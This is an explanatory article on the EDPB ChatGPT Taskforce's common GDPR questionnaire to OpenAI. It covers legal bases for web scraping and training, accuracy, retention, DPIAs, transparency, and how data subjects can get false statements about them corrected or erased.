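# The common questionnaire to OpenAI developed by the EDPB's ChatGPT Taskforce

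## Why the authorities wrote common questions for OpenAI

The common questionnaire to OpenAI is a list of questions about how OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, handles personal data. Data protection authorities from several European countries wrote it together at a time when each could investigate the company on its own. They did this in a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate their work. The list became public as the annex to the EDPB's interim report, *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, dated 23 May 2024.

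The questions are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the processing of personal data. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. The controller needs a legal basis for all processing, and Article 6 lists six. OpenAI relies largely on the sixth, legitimate interest, which applies only if the processing is necessary for that interest and the data subject's interests do not override it. Processing special categories of data, such as data on health, religion or political opinion, also requires an exception under Article 9. Article 35 requires the controller to write a risk analysis, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before high-risk processing.

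An inquiry into a chatbot starts with a questionnaire for two reasons. First, the GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that it complies, so an authority may ask it to do so. Second, much of what the authority needs to know is visible only from inside the company. For example, OpenAI trained its models partly on text from web scraping, the automated collection of large amounts of data from public web pages, so a person who has never used ChatGPT may be a data subject and have no way to find out.

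### Many authorities and no lead

A supervisory authority is the independent public body that enforces the GDPR in a country or, in Germany, also in a federal state. Article 58(1)(a) lets it order a controller to hand over any information the authority needs for its tasks, and Article 58(1)(b) lets it investigate through data protection audits. According to the interim report, several authorities used these two provisions to open investigations against OpenAI's American operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

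A large technology company does not normally face several such investigations at once. Under the one-stop-shop, a company with its main establishment in an EU country deals with that country's authority in cross-border cases. That authority leads the case, and the others may object to its draft decision. In the case on Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States, the Irish authority led, several others objected to its draft, and the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding decision. The EDPB (2023) announced on 13 April 2023 that the Irish authority had at most a month to issue a final decision in line with the binding one.

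OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so no data protection authority had the lead. *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), a newsletter from the German law firm Loschelder, explained that the authorities of all the member states were therefore equally responsible. Each could send OpenAI its own questions and, in principle, reach its own verdict.

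This changed on 15 February 2024, when the company set up OpenAI Ireland Limited and the Irish Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. The effect on cases already open is less clear. IAPP's *ChatGPT aims to consolidate regulatory risk in EU*, a notice from an association of privacy professionals, said that other countries would have to refer their concerns to Ireland. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a commentary by an Irish law firm, nevertheless found several earlier national investigations still running after the change. Loschelder's newsletter had expected this in November 2023. It argued that the German examination concerned past as well as present conduct, so a later move to Ireland would not end it. On that reading, the Irish authority leads on new cases, while the authorities already investigating the months before February 2024 remain responsible for them.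 The interim report covers that earlier period.

### From the Italian block to the taskforce

Italy's authority acted first, deciding on 31 March 2023 to block access to ChatGPT in the country (Agence Europe, *EDPB announces establishment of task force to promote cooperation and information exchange*, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the authority was worried that the training data contained details such as citizens' phone numbers and addresses, and that the model tended to invent believable stories about real people when it had no accurate answer. The authority was prepared to lift the block if OpenAI implemented a set of privacy rules by 30 April.

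The other authorities now had to decide whether to follow. Spain's case shows how little they coordinated at this stage. According to Daily Sabah (2023), Spain asked the EDPB to discuss ChatGPT, and on 13 April, the day of the discussion, the Spanish authority announced its own preliminary investigation.

According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Italian authority reported on what it had done about ChatGPT. The members then discussed the need to exchange information on such actions, so that enforcement of the GDPR would be consistent and more streamlined. They decided to launch a taskforce on possible enforcement actions concerning ChatGPT, and the EDPB's secretariat was to gather participants from interested authorities. The minutes show that joining was optional, although William Fry describes the taskforce as comprising every EU authority.

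At the same meeting, the members agreed to prepare a separate mandate on generative AI for one of the EDPB's expert subgroups. The taskforce was therefore responsible only for the cases against OpenAI, not for general industry guidance. This is why the common questionnaire asks specifically about ChatGPT and its operator, although William Fry recommends it to other companies as a checklist.

Nine months passed before the EDPB set out the taskforce's job in detail. On 16 January 2024 the plenary specified the mandate and asked for a public report. The interim report lists three tasks:

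- to exchange information between authorities on their dealings with OpenAI and on ongoing enforcement concerning ChatGPT;
- to help the authorities coordinate what they say in public about that enforcement;
- to identify quickly a list of issues on which the various enforcement actions need a common approach.

The taskforce's tasks do not include writing questions for OpenAI, but a shared questionnaire serves two of them. It helps with the first, exchanging information, because authorities that ask the same questions can share the answers. It helps with the third, listing issues, because a list of questions is already close to a list of issues.

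### The lists that authorities sent on their own

Some authorities had sent OpenAI questions long before the common questionnaire became public. In Germany, the federal states supervise private companies, so OpenAI could receive several letters from that country alone. The authority of the state of Hesse wrote to OpenAI in April 2023, in a first German round with answers due on 11 June, and again in October. In *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, a question to the Hessian parliament, Stirböck (2024) lists eight subject areas for the two rounds together but does not specify which questions belonged to which round.

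OpenAI's first answers raised new questions, which led to a second round. Loschelder credits the new list to Dieter Kugelmann, data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate and head of the AI taskforce of the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's authorities. Several German authorities sent it, and Rhineland-Palatinate's version had 79 questions. It focused on whether the processing was lawful, especially for special categories such as health data, and whether OpenAI properly met requests for access, correction and erasure. The authorities also asked whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data. The answer affects most of the other questions, because a company that cannot tell which of its data are personal will find it hard to delete them on request.

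The United Kingdom had left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has no part in the taskforce, but the ICO was asking about the same service under a closely related law. ICO (2023) sent OpenAI a letter on 15 June 2023 with ten requests and a deadline of 6 July. If OpenAI failed to provide the information, the regulator might issue an Information Notice, a formal demand that it is an offence to ignore.

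The British letter differs from the German lists in both method and subject. Where possible, the regulator asked for documents that should already have existed: the DPIAs for the GPT models, the written assessments behind any claim of legitimate interest, and complete lists of the open-source datasets and of the third parties that supplied personal data. OpenAI could cite passages in the DPIAs instead of writing new answers. Several requests were technical. The regulator wanted a description of re-identification testing, in which testers try to extract personal data from the model's output, and of defences against model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and membership inference (establishing whether a given person's data were in the training set).

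Set side by side, the two sets of questions overlap in six of the eight German areas.

| Subject area in the German questions | Corresponding request from the ICO |
|---|---|
| Principles of data processing | Steps to keep training data accurate and to correct or erase errors |
| Lawfulness of processing | Assessments of legitimate interest |
| Rights of data subjects, transparency | Number and main themes of requests and complaints from people in the UK since January 2023 |
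| Data security, data protection by design and by default | Defences against attacks, re-identification testing, filtering of outputs |
| DPIA | Copies of the DPIAs |
| Special protection of children and young people | Assessment of likely use by under-18s and of conformity with the British Children's code |
| Transfers of data outside the EU | None |
| Use by other services or companies | None |

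The common questionnaire is longer than the British letter; the law firm Philip Lee describes it as five pages of very detailed questions. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, a trade-press report, names some of its subjects, including the legal basis, transparency towards data subjects, security, retention periods and data subjects' rights. The German scheme covers all five, with retention falling under the principles of data processing, one of which limits how long a controller may store data. The ICO didn't ask about retention or how OpenAI informs the people whose data it uses. The common questionnaire is therefore closer in subject matter to the German lists than to the British letter.

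### When the authorities wrote the questionnaire and who used it

Despite that closeness, the documents do not show that either the German list of October 2023 or the common questionnaire derives from the other. The timing would allow the German list to be an early version or a national edition of the questionnaire, since the taskforce existed from April 2023 and German authorities belong to the EDPB. But the similar subjects prove little, because any lawyer who works through the GDPR from the principles to the transfer rules will arrive at much the same headings. Loschelder, writing within weeks of the second round, names Kugelmann as the German list's author and mentions no European template.

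They also do not date the drafting. The minutes of the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024) record that on 23 May 2024 one of the taskforce's coordinators reminded the members of a "sample questionnaire to the controller" for the authorities' use. The questionnaire was finished by then, and the taskforce cannot have begun it before 13 April 2023, so it was drafted within those thirteen months. A date late in that period is less likely if authorities had already put the questions to OpenAI by the time of publication.

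The minutes describe the common questionnaire as a sample, and the EDPB's press release of 24 May 2024, *Facial recognition at airports*, calls it "a possible basis" for the authorities' exchanges with OpenAI. Both descriptions mean that an authority could use the questionnaire, adapt it or ignore it. The Decoder reports that several authorities submitted it to OpenAI, but doesn't name them. These accounts are compatible, since use was optional and some authorities apparently chose to use it. No more exact count has been published, and it would be wrong to assume that every member of the EDPB sent the same five pages.

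### What shared questions could harmonise

activeMind.legal's *Data protection recommendations of the ChatGPT task force when using LLM*, another law firm's commentary, says that the taskforce drafted the questionnaire to achieve a coordinated approach to the investigations. The mechanism is simple enough. If the Spanish and the Italian authority each ask in their own words where the training data came from, they will get two answers that differ in scope and detail, and neither can easily tell whether a difference lies in the facts or in the question. With the same wording, the answers become comparable. A contradiction between them then points to a problem at the company, and two authorities that still reach different results know that they disagree about the law.

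Common questions also save work, which the members had in mind when they spoke of streamlining in April 2023. A small authority without machine learning specialists can use questions that better-equipped authorities helped to write, and OpenAI can prepare one body of evidence instead of answering a new list from each authority. The authorities will also have examined the same issues, even if they later disagree.

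The questionnaire's limits are mostly legal. OpenAI has to answer it only when an individual authority uses its power under Article 58, and the taskforce could not oblige any authority to do that. The authorities are also independent of their own governments. When Stirböck asked how Hesse's government rated OpenAI's answers, the interior minister replied that only the state's data protection authority was competent to examine the company, and that the authority took no instructions from the government.

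Common questions also could not replace the missing lead authority. In the procedure that ended the dispute over Meta, a lead authority drafts a decision, the other authorities object, and the EDPB can finally vote on it. No such draft existed for ChatGPT before February 2024. Authorities could compare OpenAI's answers and still disagree over, for example, whether legitimate interest can justify web scraping, and the taskforce had no power to decide between them. Comparison was also harder because OpenAI kept changing the service, so an authority with answers from June 2023 and another with answers from a year later might be assessing different practices.

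The interim report has a similarly modest standing. The EDPB's deputy chair, who presided over this item at the May 2024 meeting, stressed that it would not be an EDPB report, since the board was mainly providing a platform for authorities to work together. The members "took note" of it and decided to publish it. By contrast, an opinion on facial recognition at airports, on the same day's agenda, was put to a formal vote, with 16 EU members in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining. Judging by the minutes, William Fry's description of the report as setting out the EDPB's own preliminary views gives it too much weight.

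According to the report's disclaimer, quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, its positions "reflect the common denominator" that the authorities agreed on in interpreting the GDPR, for the matters within the scope of their investigations. Because the positions include only what every authority could accept, they may well require less than a strict authority thinks the law demands. If the report does not address a point, the authorities may have disagreed about it or may not have examined it yet, so OpenAI cannot take the omission as approval. According to the minutes, the report also does not prejudge any authority's analysis in its own investigation, which leaves each authority free to go beyond the agreed positions or depart from them.

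## The questions on data sources and legal basis

The common questionnaire begins on page 9 of the interim report. Its second part is headed "Principles relating to processing of personal data", the title of Article 5 GDPR. Keber (2024), in *KI, Datenschutz und öffentliche Verwaltung*, places the questions on accuracy under letter (d) of that part. Accuracy is also letter (d) in Article 5(1), so the questionnaire seems to follow the article's order.

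Keber heads the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which publishes an index to official guidance on AI. The index, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), gives page numbers for six subjects in the questionnaire and shows where the main text of the interim report discusses them.

| Subject | GDPR provision | Page of the questions | Discussion in the main text |
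|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation and data minimisation | Article 5(1)(b) and (c) | 10 | None |
| Accuracy | Article 5(1)(d) | 11 | From paragraph 29 |
| DPIA | Article 35 | 11 | None |
| Legal basis, including special categories | Articles 6 and 9 | 12–13 | From paragraph 13 |
| Transparency and information | Articles 5(1)(a) and 12 onwards | 13 | Paragraphs 27–28 |
| Who is the controller | Articles 26 and 28 | 14 | From paragraph 23, only as part of fairness |

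The index is incomplete because it gives no page for questions on data subjects' rights, although The Decoder lists those rights among the questionnaire's subjects. It shows that the taskforce asked about purposes, data minimisation and the DPIA but gave no view on them in the main text. A company preparing its answers on those subjects has to work from the GDPR and from guidance by individual authorities.

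### Purposes and sources

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to reuse it in a way that conflicts with them. The purpose comes first because the other tests depend on it. In May 2024 guidance quoted by Keber, Germany's Datenschutzkonferenz explained that an authority can check whether processing was necessary only if the controller fixed a concrete purpose beforehand.

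This is awkward for a general-purpose language model, since its developer can't foresee everything people will do with it. The French authority, the CNIL, offers a workable answer in its recommendations, which Keber also quotes. The developer has to state the type of system, for example a large language model, and list the capabilities it can reasonably foresee, such as answering questions, translating and writing computer code. An authority can then compare the stated purpose with the product, which it can't do with a phrase like "improving our services". *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the Italian authority objected to this kind of wording in OpenAI's privacy policy, because readers could hardly connect it with training a generative model on their chats.

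Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits the controller to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. To judge whether OpenAI met this standard, an authority has to know what it collected and where. The authority can check an answer that lists each dataset with its compiler, date and size, and describes the personal data in it and the material OpenAI left out. It can then draw a sample from a named dataset and look for telephone numbers. "Publicly available information" is too vague an answer, because it covers both a newspaper archive and a forum for people with a chronic illness. The ICO demanded complete lists, which guard against such answers.

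The authority needs to know what is in the dataset, even if the developer replies that it did not set out to collect personal data. The CNIL says that names and addresses often appear by accident in comments or other text, and it applies its data protection recommendations to these cases. It suggests that developers search for such data after collection, by hand or with software that recognises names, and delete what they find. An answer that includes the results of such a search is much stronger than one that only states the developer's intent.

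### A legal basis for each stage

The questions on legal basis follow on pages 12 and 13. In the main text, the taskforce divided the processing into five stages, which Philip Lee lists as follows:

1. collecting training data, by web scraping or by reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing the data, which includes filtering;
3. training the model;
4. handling prompts and producing output;
5. training ChatGPT with prompts.

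Each stage needs its own legal basis because Article 6 applies to each processing of personal data, and ChatGPT involves several. The stages also concern different people. Someone who complained about a landlord in an online forum in 2015 may be a data subject in the first three stages without ever having dealt with OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot justify the processing by a contract with that person. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT does have a contract, and OpenAI has to process the question to answer it. Once OpenAI has answered, it no longer needs the question to perform the contract, so it needs another justification to train a model on it.

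OpenAI's position reflects this division. Chiara reports that the company relied on the contract for providing the service and on legitimate interest for training. According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, a law firm's summary, it invoked legitimate interest separately for web scraping and for the use of text and files that users had supplied. OpenAI can tell users, as they type, that it may train on their prompts, and activeMind.legal notes that the taskforce gave this information considerable weight. A person whose data is scraped from a forum gets no such notice when it is collected. A single assessment of "training" that covers both groups would therefore be a poor answer, even though the legal basis is the same.

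It is less clear how far unlawful processing at one stage affects the lawfulness of the next. The Hamburg authority argued in July 2024, in theses that Keber reproduces, that a language model stores no personal data. On that view, developers must still train lawfully, but unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB addressed both issues in its Opinion 28/2024. Regardless of who is right, the collection stage needs its own legal basis, even if the chatbot service is later run lawfully.

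### The three-part test for legitimate interest

A controller can rely on Article 6(1)(f) as a legal basis only if it passes three tests.

The interest itself must be legitimate, which is rarely the difficult part. The CNIL would normally accept an interest in offering users a conversational agent, even if the motive is commercial. It would refuse an interest in building a system that the developer could not lawfully put into use.

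The processing must also be necessary for that interest. According to the CNIL, the developer has to show that it needs personal data at all, that it needs them in a form that identifies people, and that it needs a technique that uses so much of them. Saying that language models need enormous amounts of text would be a weak answer because, even if true, it does not explain why the text has to contain people's home addresses. An authority could check a comparison between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, or a record of the alternatives the developer tried and why it rejected them.

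Finally, the interests and rights of the data subjects must not outweigh the developer's interest. On the developer's side, the CNIL accepts wider benefits, such as better access to information or health care. It weighs these against risks from three sources. Collection can invade privacy and discourage people from speaking freely online. Training and storage can lead to leaks and make it hard for people to exercise their rights. A finished system can spread false statements about real people. Ashurst adds two factors from the interim report, the data subjects' reasonable expectations and the controller's safeguards.

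The taskforce thought safeguards could tip this balance in the controller's favour. *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex Chambers, quotes its examples. A developer could set precise collection criteria, exclude certain categories of data and certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training. The last is the most demanding, since a developer that fully achieved it would have no personal data left to train on.

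Because Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the controller, a list of safeguards is an incomplete answer. The authority also needs to know when each safeguard came into use, which datasets it covered and how much personal data got past it.

### Why public data are not "manifestly made public"

Web pages often contain special categories of data, such as a local newspaper's report of a councillor's cancer or a relative's pictures of a baptism. Processing such data requires an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis. The exception in Article 9(2)(e), for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public", seems to fit web scraping.

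The taskforce read the exception for data manifestly made public by the data subject narrowly. As Philip Lee explains, the controller has to establish that the data subject intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. It is not enough that anyone can open the page. The councillor in the example took no such action, but a politician who announces a religious conversion on an open website probably did.

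The taskforce also acknowledged that a developer can hardly examine each case when it scrapes on a large scale. This makes the exception harder to use, because it depends on a fact about each person that the scraper doesn't know. Automated filtering is the practical alternative, and 5 Essex Chambers mentions it as one of the possible safeguards. A good answer to the questions on special categories would therefore describe the filter, the kinds of data it detects and its error rate. It would also have to address the sensitive data that the filter misses, because the developer still needs an exception for that data. In 2024 the taskforce did not identify one that would reliably cover it.

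### The question that the taskforce left open

The taskforce described what could make web scraping lawful, but it did not say whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful or give developers a clear rule. Commentators could read the result in opposite ways. Philip Lee found the interim report "perhaps more accepting than many were expecting". activeMind.legal recalled that the Dutch authority had called web scraping hard to reconcile with data protection law and had doubted that legitimate interest would suffice.

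The taskforce replied that investigations were still pending, and it was right on the law, since only the authorities could decide a case. However, Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, from a compliance news service, mentions reports that several authorities wanted the taskforce's recommendations before they went further. If those reports are correct, the taskforce was leaving the decision to authorities that were themselves waiting for its guidance.

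### OpenAI's answers to the Italian authority

No authority has published OpenAI's answers to the common questionnaire. The closest substitute is its answers to Italy's own requests. Chiara dates the first request, about how ChatGPT works, to 4 April 2023, nine days before the EDPB set up the taskforce. A second, on age verification, followed on 6 October. The answers can still show how the questions on sources and legal basis work in practice.

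OpenAI named three kinds of source: publicly available internet data, data licensed from third parties, and data from users or the company's human trainers. It later added that 99% of the data for pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available archive of web pages, and that the other 1% was licensed. Neither Common Crawl nor any third party took part in preparing the datasets.

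The last point supports the conclusion that OpenAI alone decided how to use the data and was therefore the controller. The percentages show that nearly everything depended on the justification for using public web data, but they are less useful than they look. The words "such as" leave the list of sources open, and the name Common Crawl does not identify which of the archive's many collections OpenAI used. The split also covers only pre-training, so it does not show how much users' chats contributed later. As Chiara reports them, these answers would be enough for a question about kinds of source, but not for one that asked for an inventory.

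OpenAI listed filtering measures at several stages. When collecting data, it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data and avoided the dark web. It used Azure Cognitive Services, a set of Microsoft software tools, to remove personal information. It also told outside collaborators to keep personal data out of the datasets for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a trained model. Users could opt out of having their conversations used for training, and people could object to the use of their data through an online form.

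These measures resemble the taskforce's examples quite closely, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But Chiara's account includes no measurements. It leaves out how much personal data makes a site too risky to include, what share of names the software missed, and whether the software could recognise a sentence about someone's illness that contained no telephone number or address. Without this information, an authority can't tell whether OpenAI's filtering protected anyone.

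To support its answer on legal basis, OpenAI submitted a written assessment of its legitimate interest and a DPIA. The Italian authority found that these documents did not prove that the company had identified its legal basis by the time it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's privacy notice had also not mentioned legitimate interest as a basis for training. In April 2023 the authority had required the company to stop relying on its contract with users to justify training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that legitimate interest had been the basis from the start.

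Chiara notes that OpenAI responded in substance to all the requests. Its answers were still insufficient, because accountability under Article 5(2) requires evidence from the time of the decision, which a company cannot provide if it writes its first assessment after receiving the questions. An authority that uses the common questionnaire should therefore ask for dated versions of each assessment.

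In its decision fining OpenAI, the Italian authority found that the company had not proved that it chose a legal basis for the training beforehand. The authority did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and referred that question to Ireland. Citing the case as a ruling against web scraping therefore overstates it.

### What the EDPB expected by July 2026

On 7 July 2026, two years after the interim report, the EDPB adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation, so the final text may differ. The guidelines apply to private organisations that scrape personal data to train generative AI, and to those that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped, such as an existing archive.

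The EDPB now suggests much of what OpenAI's answers to Italy left out about data sources. It proposes that developers set precise collection criteria in advance and draw up an inventory of the data. They could exclude websites that structurally contain certain types of data and those whose operators clearly oppose scraping. They should also consider whether synthetic data, which software generates, could replace personal data. After collection, they could filter by syntax, which catches items with a regular form such as e-mail addresses, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest. The EDPB also recommends timestamping the data, which would let an authority establish when the developer collected them.

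The guidelines treat legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for scraping, subject to the same three conditions. This answers part of what the taskforce left open in 2024. Web scraping for AI training is not unlawful in principle, but each developer has to justify its own scraping. The list of helpful safeguards now also includes collecting only freely accessible data and limiting the risk that a model memorises and reproduces personal data.

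The largest change concerns the sensitive data that filters miss. The EDPB thinks a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *GC and Others*, may be relevant. The case concerned search engines, which also process sensitive data from other people's websites without seeking them out. The court applied the Article 9 prohibition to a search engine's operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, a developer might be able to defend incidental and residual collection of special categories of data if it had taken measures to prevent both their collection and their dissemination. A developer without working filters would have little basis for this defence. The EDPB expects a case-by-case analysis before anyone relies on it.

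### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would expressly state that a controller may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the data subject's interests prevail. Another would add an exception to Article 9 for special categories of personal data that remain in AI training data despite the developer's measures to avoid them. The developer would have to remove such data on finding them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the system's output.

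The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. The guidelines of July 2026 still apply Articles 6 and 9 as they stand. If the amendments became law as proposed, the second amendment would matter more to developers because it would give them a written exception, whereas they now have only an analogy with search engines. The first amendment would mostly confirm a legal basis that the EDPB already accepts in principle. Developers would still have to show that they needed the personal data and that their interest outweighed that of the people concerned.

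## The questions on safeguards, transparency and people's rights

A valid legal basis allows OpenAI to process personal data, but OpenAI also has duties on accuracy, on retention and towards people who complain, which other parts of the common questionnaire cover. Retention and security come just after accuracy in Article 5(1) of the GDPR, as letters (e) and (f), so the questions on them probably come between those on accuracy and those on the DPIA. Data subjects' rights follow transparency in the GDPR, and perhaps in the questionnaire too.

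### Accuracy

Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data, taking into account the purpose of the processing. William Fry explains that the taskforce distinguished the data that go into ChatGPT from the text that comes out, and accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train a model, not to provide accurate information. A developer can therefore argue that an outdated web page is acceptable training data because it can still serve that purpose.

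People often take ChatGPT's output as fact, so the taskforce expected OpenAI to explain that ChatGPT generates text from probabilities and to warn users that the text may be biased or invented. Such warnings help with transparency, but "they are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. The principle protects the people the text describes. A warning may stop a reader from believing that a named teacher has a criminal record, but the sentence about the teacher is still false, and ChatGPT may produce it again.

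Ashurst adds that the taskforce wanted technical measures to prevent or correct inaccurate output. An authority can check OpenAI's answer if it includes error rates for statements about real people, the model version, the test questions, and the results before and after each measure. A general score for factual accuracy is weaker evidence, since a model that names every capital city correctly may still invent details about a private person's career.

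### Retention and security

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a controller may keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose requires, so answering a question about retention with "as long as necessary" merely repeats the law. An AI developer may hold scraped pages, filtered datasets, chats, account records and backups. A usable answer states how long each of these is kept or what event triggers its deletion, and includes logs that an authority can compare with that schedule.

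OpenAI let users delete their accounts permanently, as Chiara notes, but closing an account does not undo any training already done on the user's chats. OpenAI's answer should therefore cover the copies of those chats in its training datasets as well as the account.

Article 5(1)(f) covers security, and Article 32 covers it in more detail, requiring protection appropriate to the risk. Some risks, such as data breaches, are common to all online services. News of a breach prompted the Italian inquiry into OpenAI, according to the resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Other risks are specific to AI models. When the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the EDPB for an opinion on such models, it pointed to membership inference and model inversion as weaknesses that could result in the processing of personal data. The ICO had also asked about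 leaks through the model's output.

Encryption can stop an intruder from reading stolen files, but it doesn't prevent a customer from getting the model to output personal data. A security certificate for a data centre doesn't address that risk either, so the authority needs the results of attack tests, with the model version, the method, the number of attempts and the amount of personal data the testers recovered.

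### The DPIA

Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the controller's measures against those risks. The controller must also review the DPIA when the risk changes, so an authority can compare the dates of its versions with the dates on which OpenAI released new models and functions. If OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, for example, a DPIA written earlier would not cover false statements that come from search results.

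A DPIA would also be too narrow if it considered only account holders and left out the people whose data OpenAI scraped. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing. The authority can check its own files for a record of that consultation.

### Transparency and fairness

The GDPR has two sets of rules on informing people. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, as OpenAI does with prompts. Article 14 applies when the data come from elsewhere, as with web scraping.

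The taskforce said that OpenAI must inform users "clearly and demonstrably" that it may train on their prompts, according to Global Relay, which quotes those words. Ashurst adds that users should also be told they can opt out. "Demonstrably" means that OpenAI must be able to prove it informed users. Dated copies of each notice, with screenshots of where it appeared during registration, would show what a user saw in January 2023, while a link to today's privacy policy would not.

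The taskforce was more lenient about scraped data. Article 14(5)(b) exempts a controller from informing people individually if that is impossible or would take a disproportionate effort, and the taskforce accepted that this could apply to web scraping. The controller must still protect people's rights and interests, including by making the information public. OpenAI would have to show why it could not contact people and where someone who has never used ChatGPT could find the notice. It may also have to treat some sources differently from others, since writing to the author of a blog with a contact address takes much less effort than tracing someone named in a forum post.

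Article 5(1)(a) requires fairness as well as transparency. The taskforce took fairness to mean that a company may not "transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects". As Silicon Republic reports, OpenAI cannot do this with a clause in its terms that makes users responsible for their chat inputs. The taskforce reasoned that people will eventually enter personal data into any public chatbot. If a man pastes his sister's medical letter into ChatGPT and parts of it later appear in a stranger's chat, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its terms, which the sister never agreed to, prohibited the input.

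OpenAI had described measures to deal with this problem, but Global Relay notes that the taskforce had not yet examined them. An authority would need evidence of what the measures do, such as how often a filter removes health data from chats before training, so an answer that only cites the terms of use would not be enough.

### Data subjects' rights

Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR give people rights including access to their data, rectification (correction), erasure and objection. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request. The taskforce called it imperative that people can exercise these rights easily and encouraged OpenAI to keep improving its procedures.

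According to activeMind.legal, people could exercise some rights by e-mail and others in their account settings, which people without an account cannot use. People could object to training through an online form, which according to Chiara was linked directly to the privacy policy. The form is a reasonable route for someone who already suspects that OpenAI has their data.

A description of these channels shows only that people can make requests. To find out whether the requests achieve anything, an authority needs the number of requests for each right, the outcomes, the reasons for refusals and the response times, with separate figures for people who don't use ChatGPT. It can also have a member of staff send a request as a test. OpenAI might reply that it cannot tell which "Anna Schmidt" in its datasets sent the request. Article 11 relieves a controller of most of its duties to act on such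 requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person, but the controller must then let the person supply more information, such as the address of the web page where their data appears.

The German lists cover children and data transfers outside the EU, but neither subject appears in The Decoder's summary of the questionnaire or in the Baden-Württemberg index. The summary and the index are both selective, so the taskforce may still have asked about these subjects. An authority that needs answers on either one can add its own questions.

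### Correcting a false statement about a person

Suppose ChatGPT generates a false statement that a pharmacist in Graz lost her licence for fraud, and she asks OpenAI to correct it. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data about her corrected without undue delay. Several parts of the questionnaire are relevant to her case.

| Subject | What the authority needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often ChatGPT repeats the claim, and what OpenAI does to prevent invented statements |
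| Retention | Whether OpenAI still holds the pages about her that it used for training |
| DPIA | Whether OpenAI foresaw false statements about people and planned a remedy |
| Transparency | Whether she could find out how to complain without opening an account |
| Rights | When OpenAI replied, what it offered and why it refused a correction |

OpenAI first has to find where the error came from. *Large Language Models und personenbezogene Daten*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), explains that a chatbot consists of more than its language model. Filters process the input and output, and the system may add material from a database or an internet search to the user's prompt. If the claim about the pharmacist came from a web page in the search results, OpenAI can exclude that page. If the model generated the claim itself, there is no entry that an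 employee could open and edit.

OpenAI proposed that people ask for erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity made rectification unfeasible. The Hamburg paper gives a reason why rectification is difficult. A model's output depends on billions of parameters, the numerical values set during training, and the paper argues that developers cannot adjust them selectively without endangering the whole model. It cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic altered a single feature in a model, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a chatbot that would talk only about the bridge. But Anthropic strengthened the feature on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that every small correction would do similar damage.

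The explanation also raises a problem for OpenAI's offer, because if nobody can edit the parameters to correct a statement, nobody can edit them to erase it either. Erasure must then happen in the stored training data or through a filter on the output. Global Relay understands the offer as a filter, which means people cannot get a false statement corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it again. That may satisfy someone who wants to be left alone. But the pharmacist may want customers to find accurate information about her, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss her could itself look suspicious.

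The Decoder quotes the taskforce's view that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the law. An authority should therefore accept erasure as a substitute only if OpenAI can show three things.

- It tried to correct the statement. The same technique that adds search results to a prompt could add a correction whenever someone asks about the pharmacist. OpenAI would have to explain why this did not work or would have caused greater harm, for example because it had to keep a list of people and the false claims about them.
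- The block works. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, one clean answer proves little. If the false claim appears in one answer out of twenty, and the answers are independent, twenty test questions will all come back clean about 36% of the time. It takes 59 clean answers in a row to push that chance below 5%. The tests should also vary the wording and the language, and check that the block does not silence answers about other people with her name.
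- She had a real choice. OpenAI should have told her within the time limit why it could not correct the statement and what erasure would cover.

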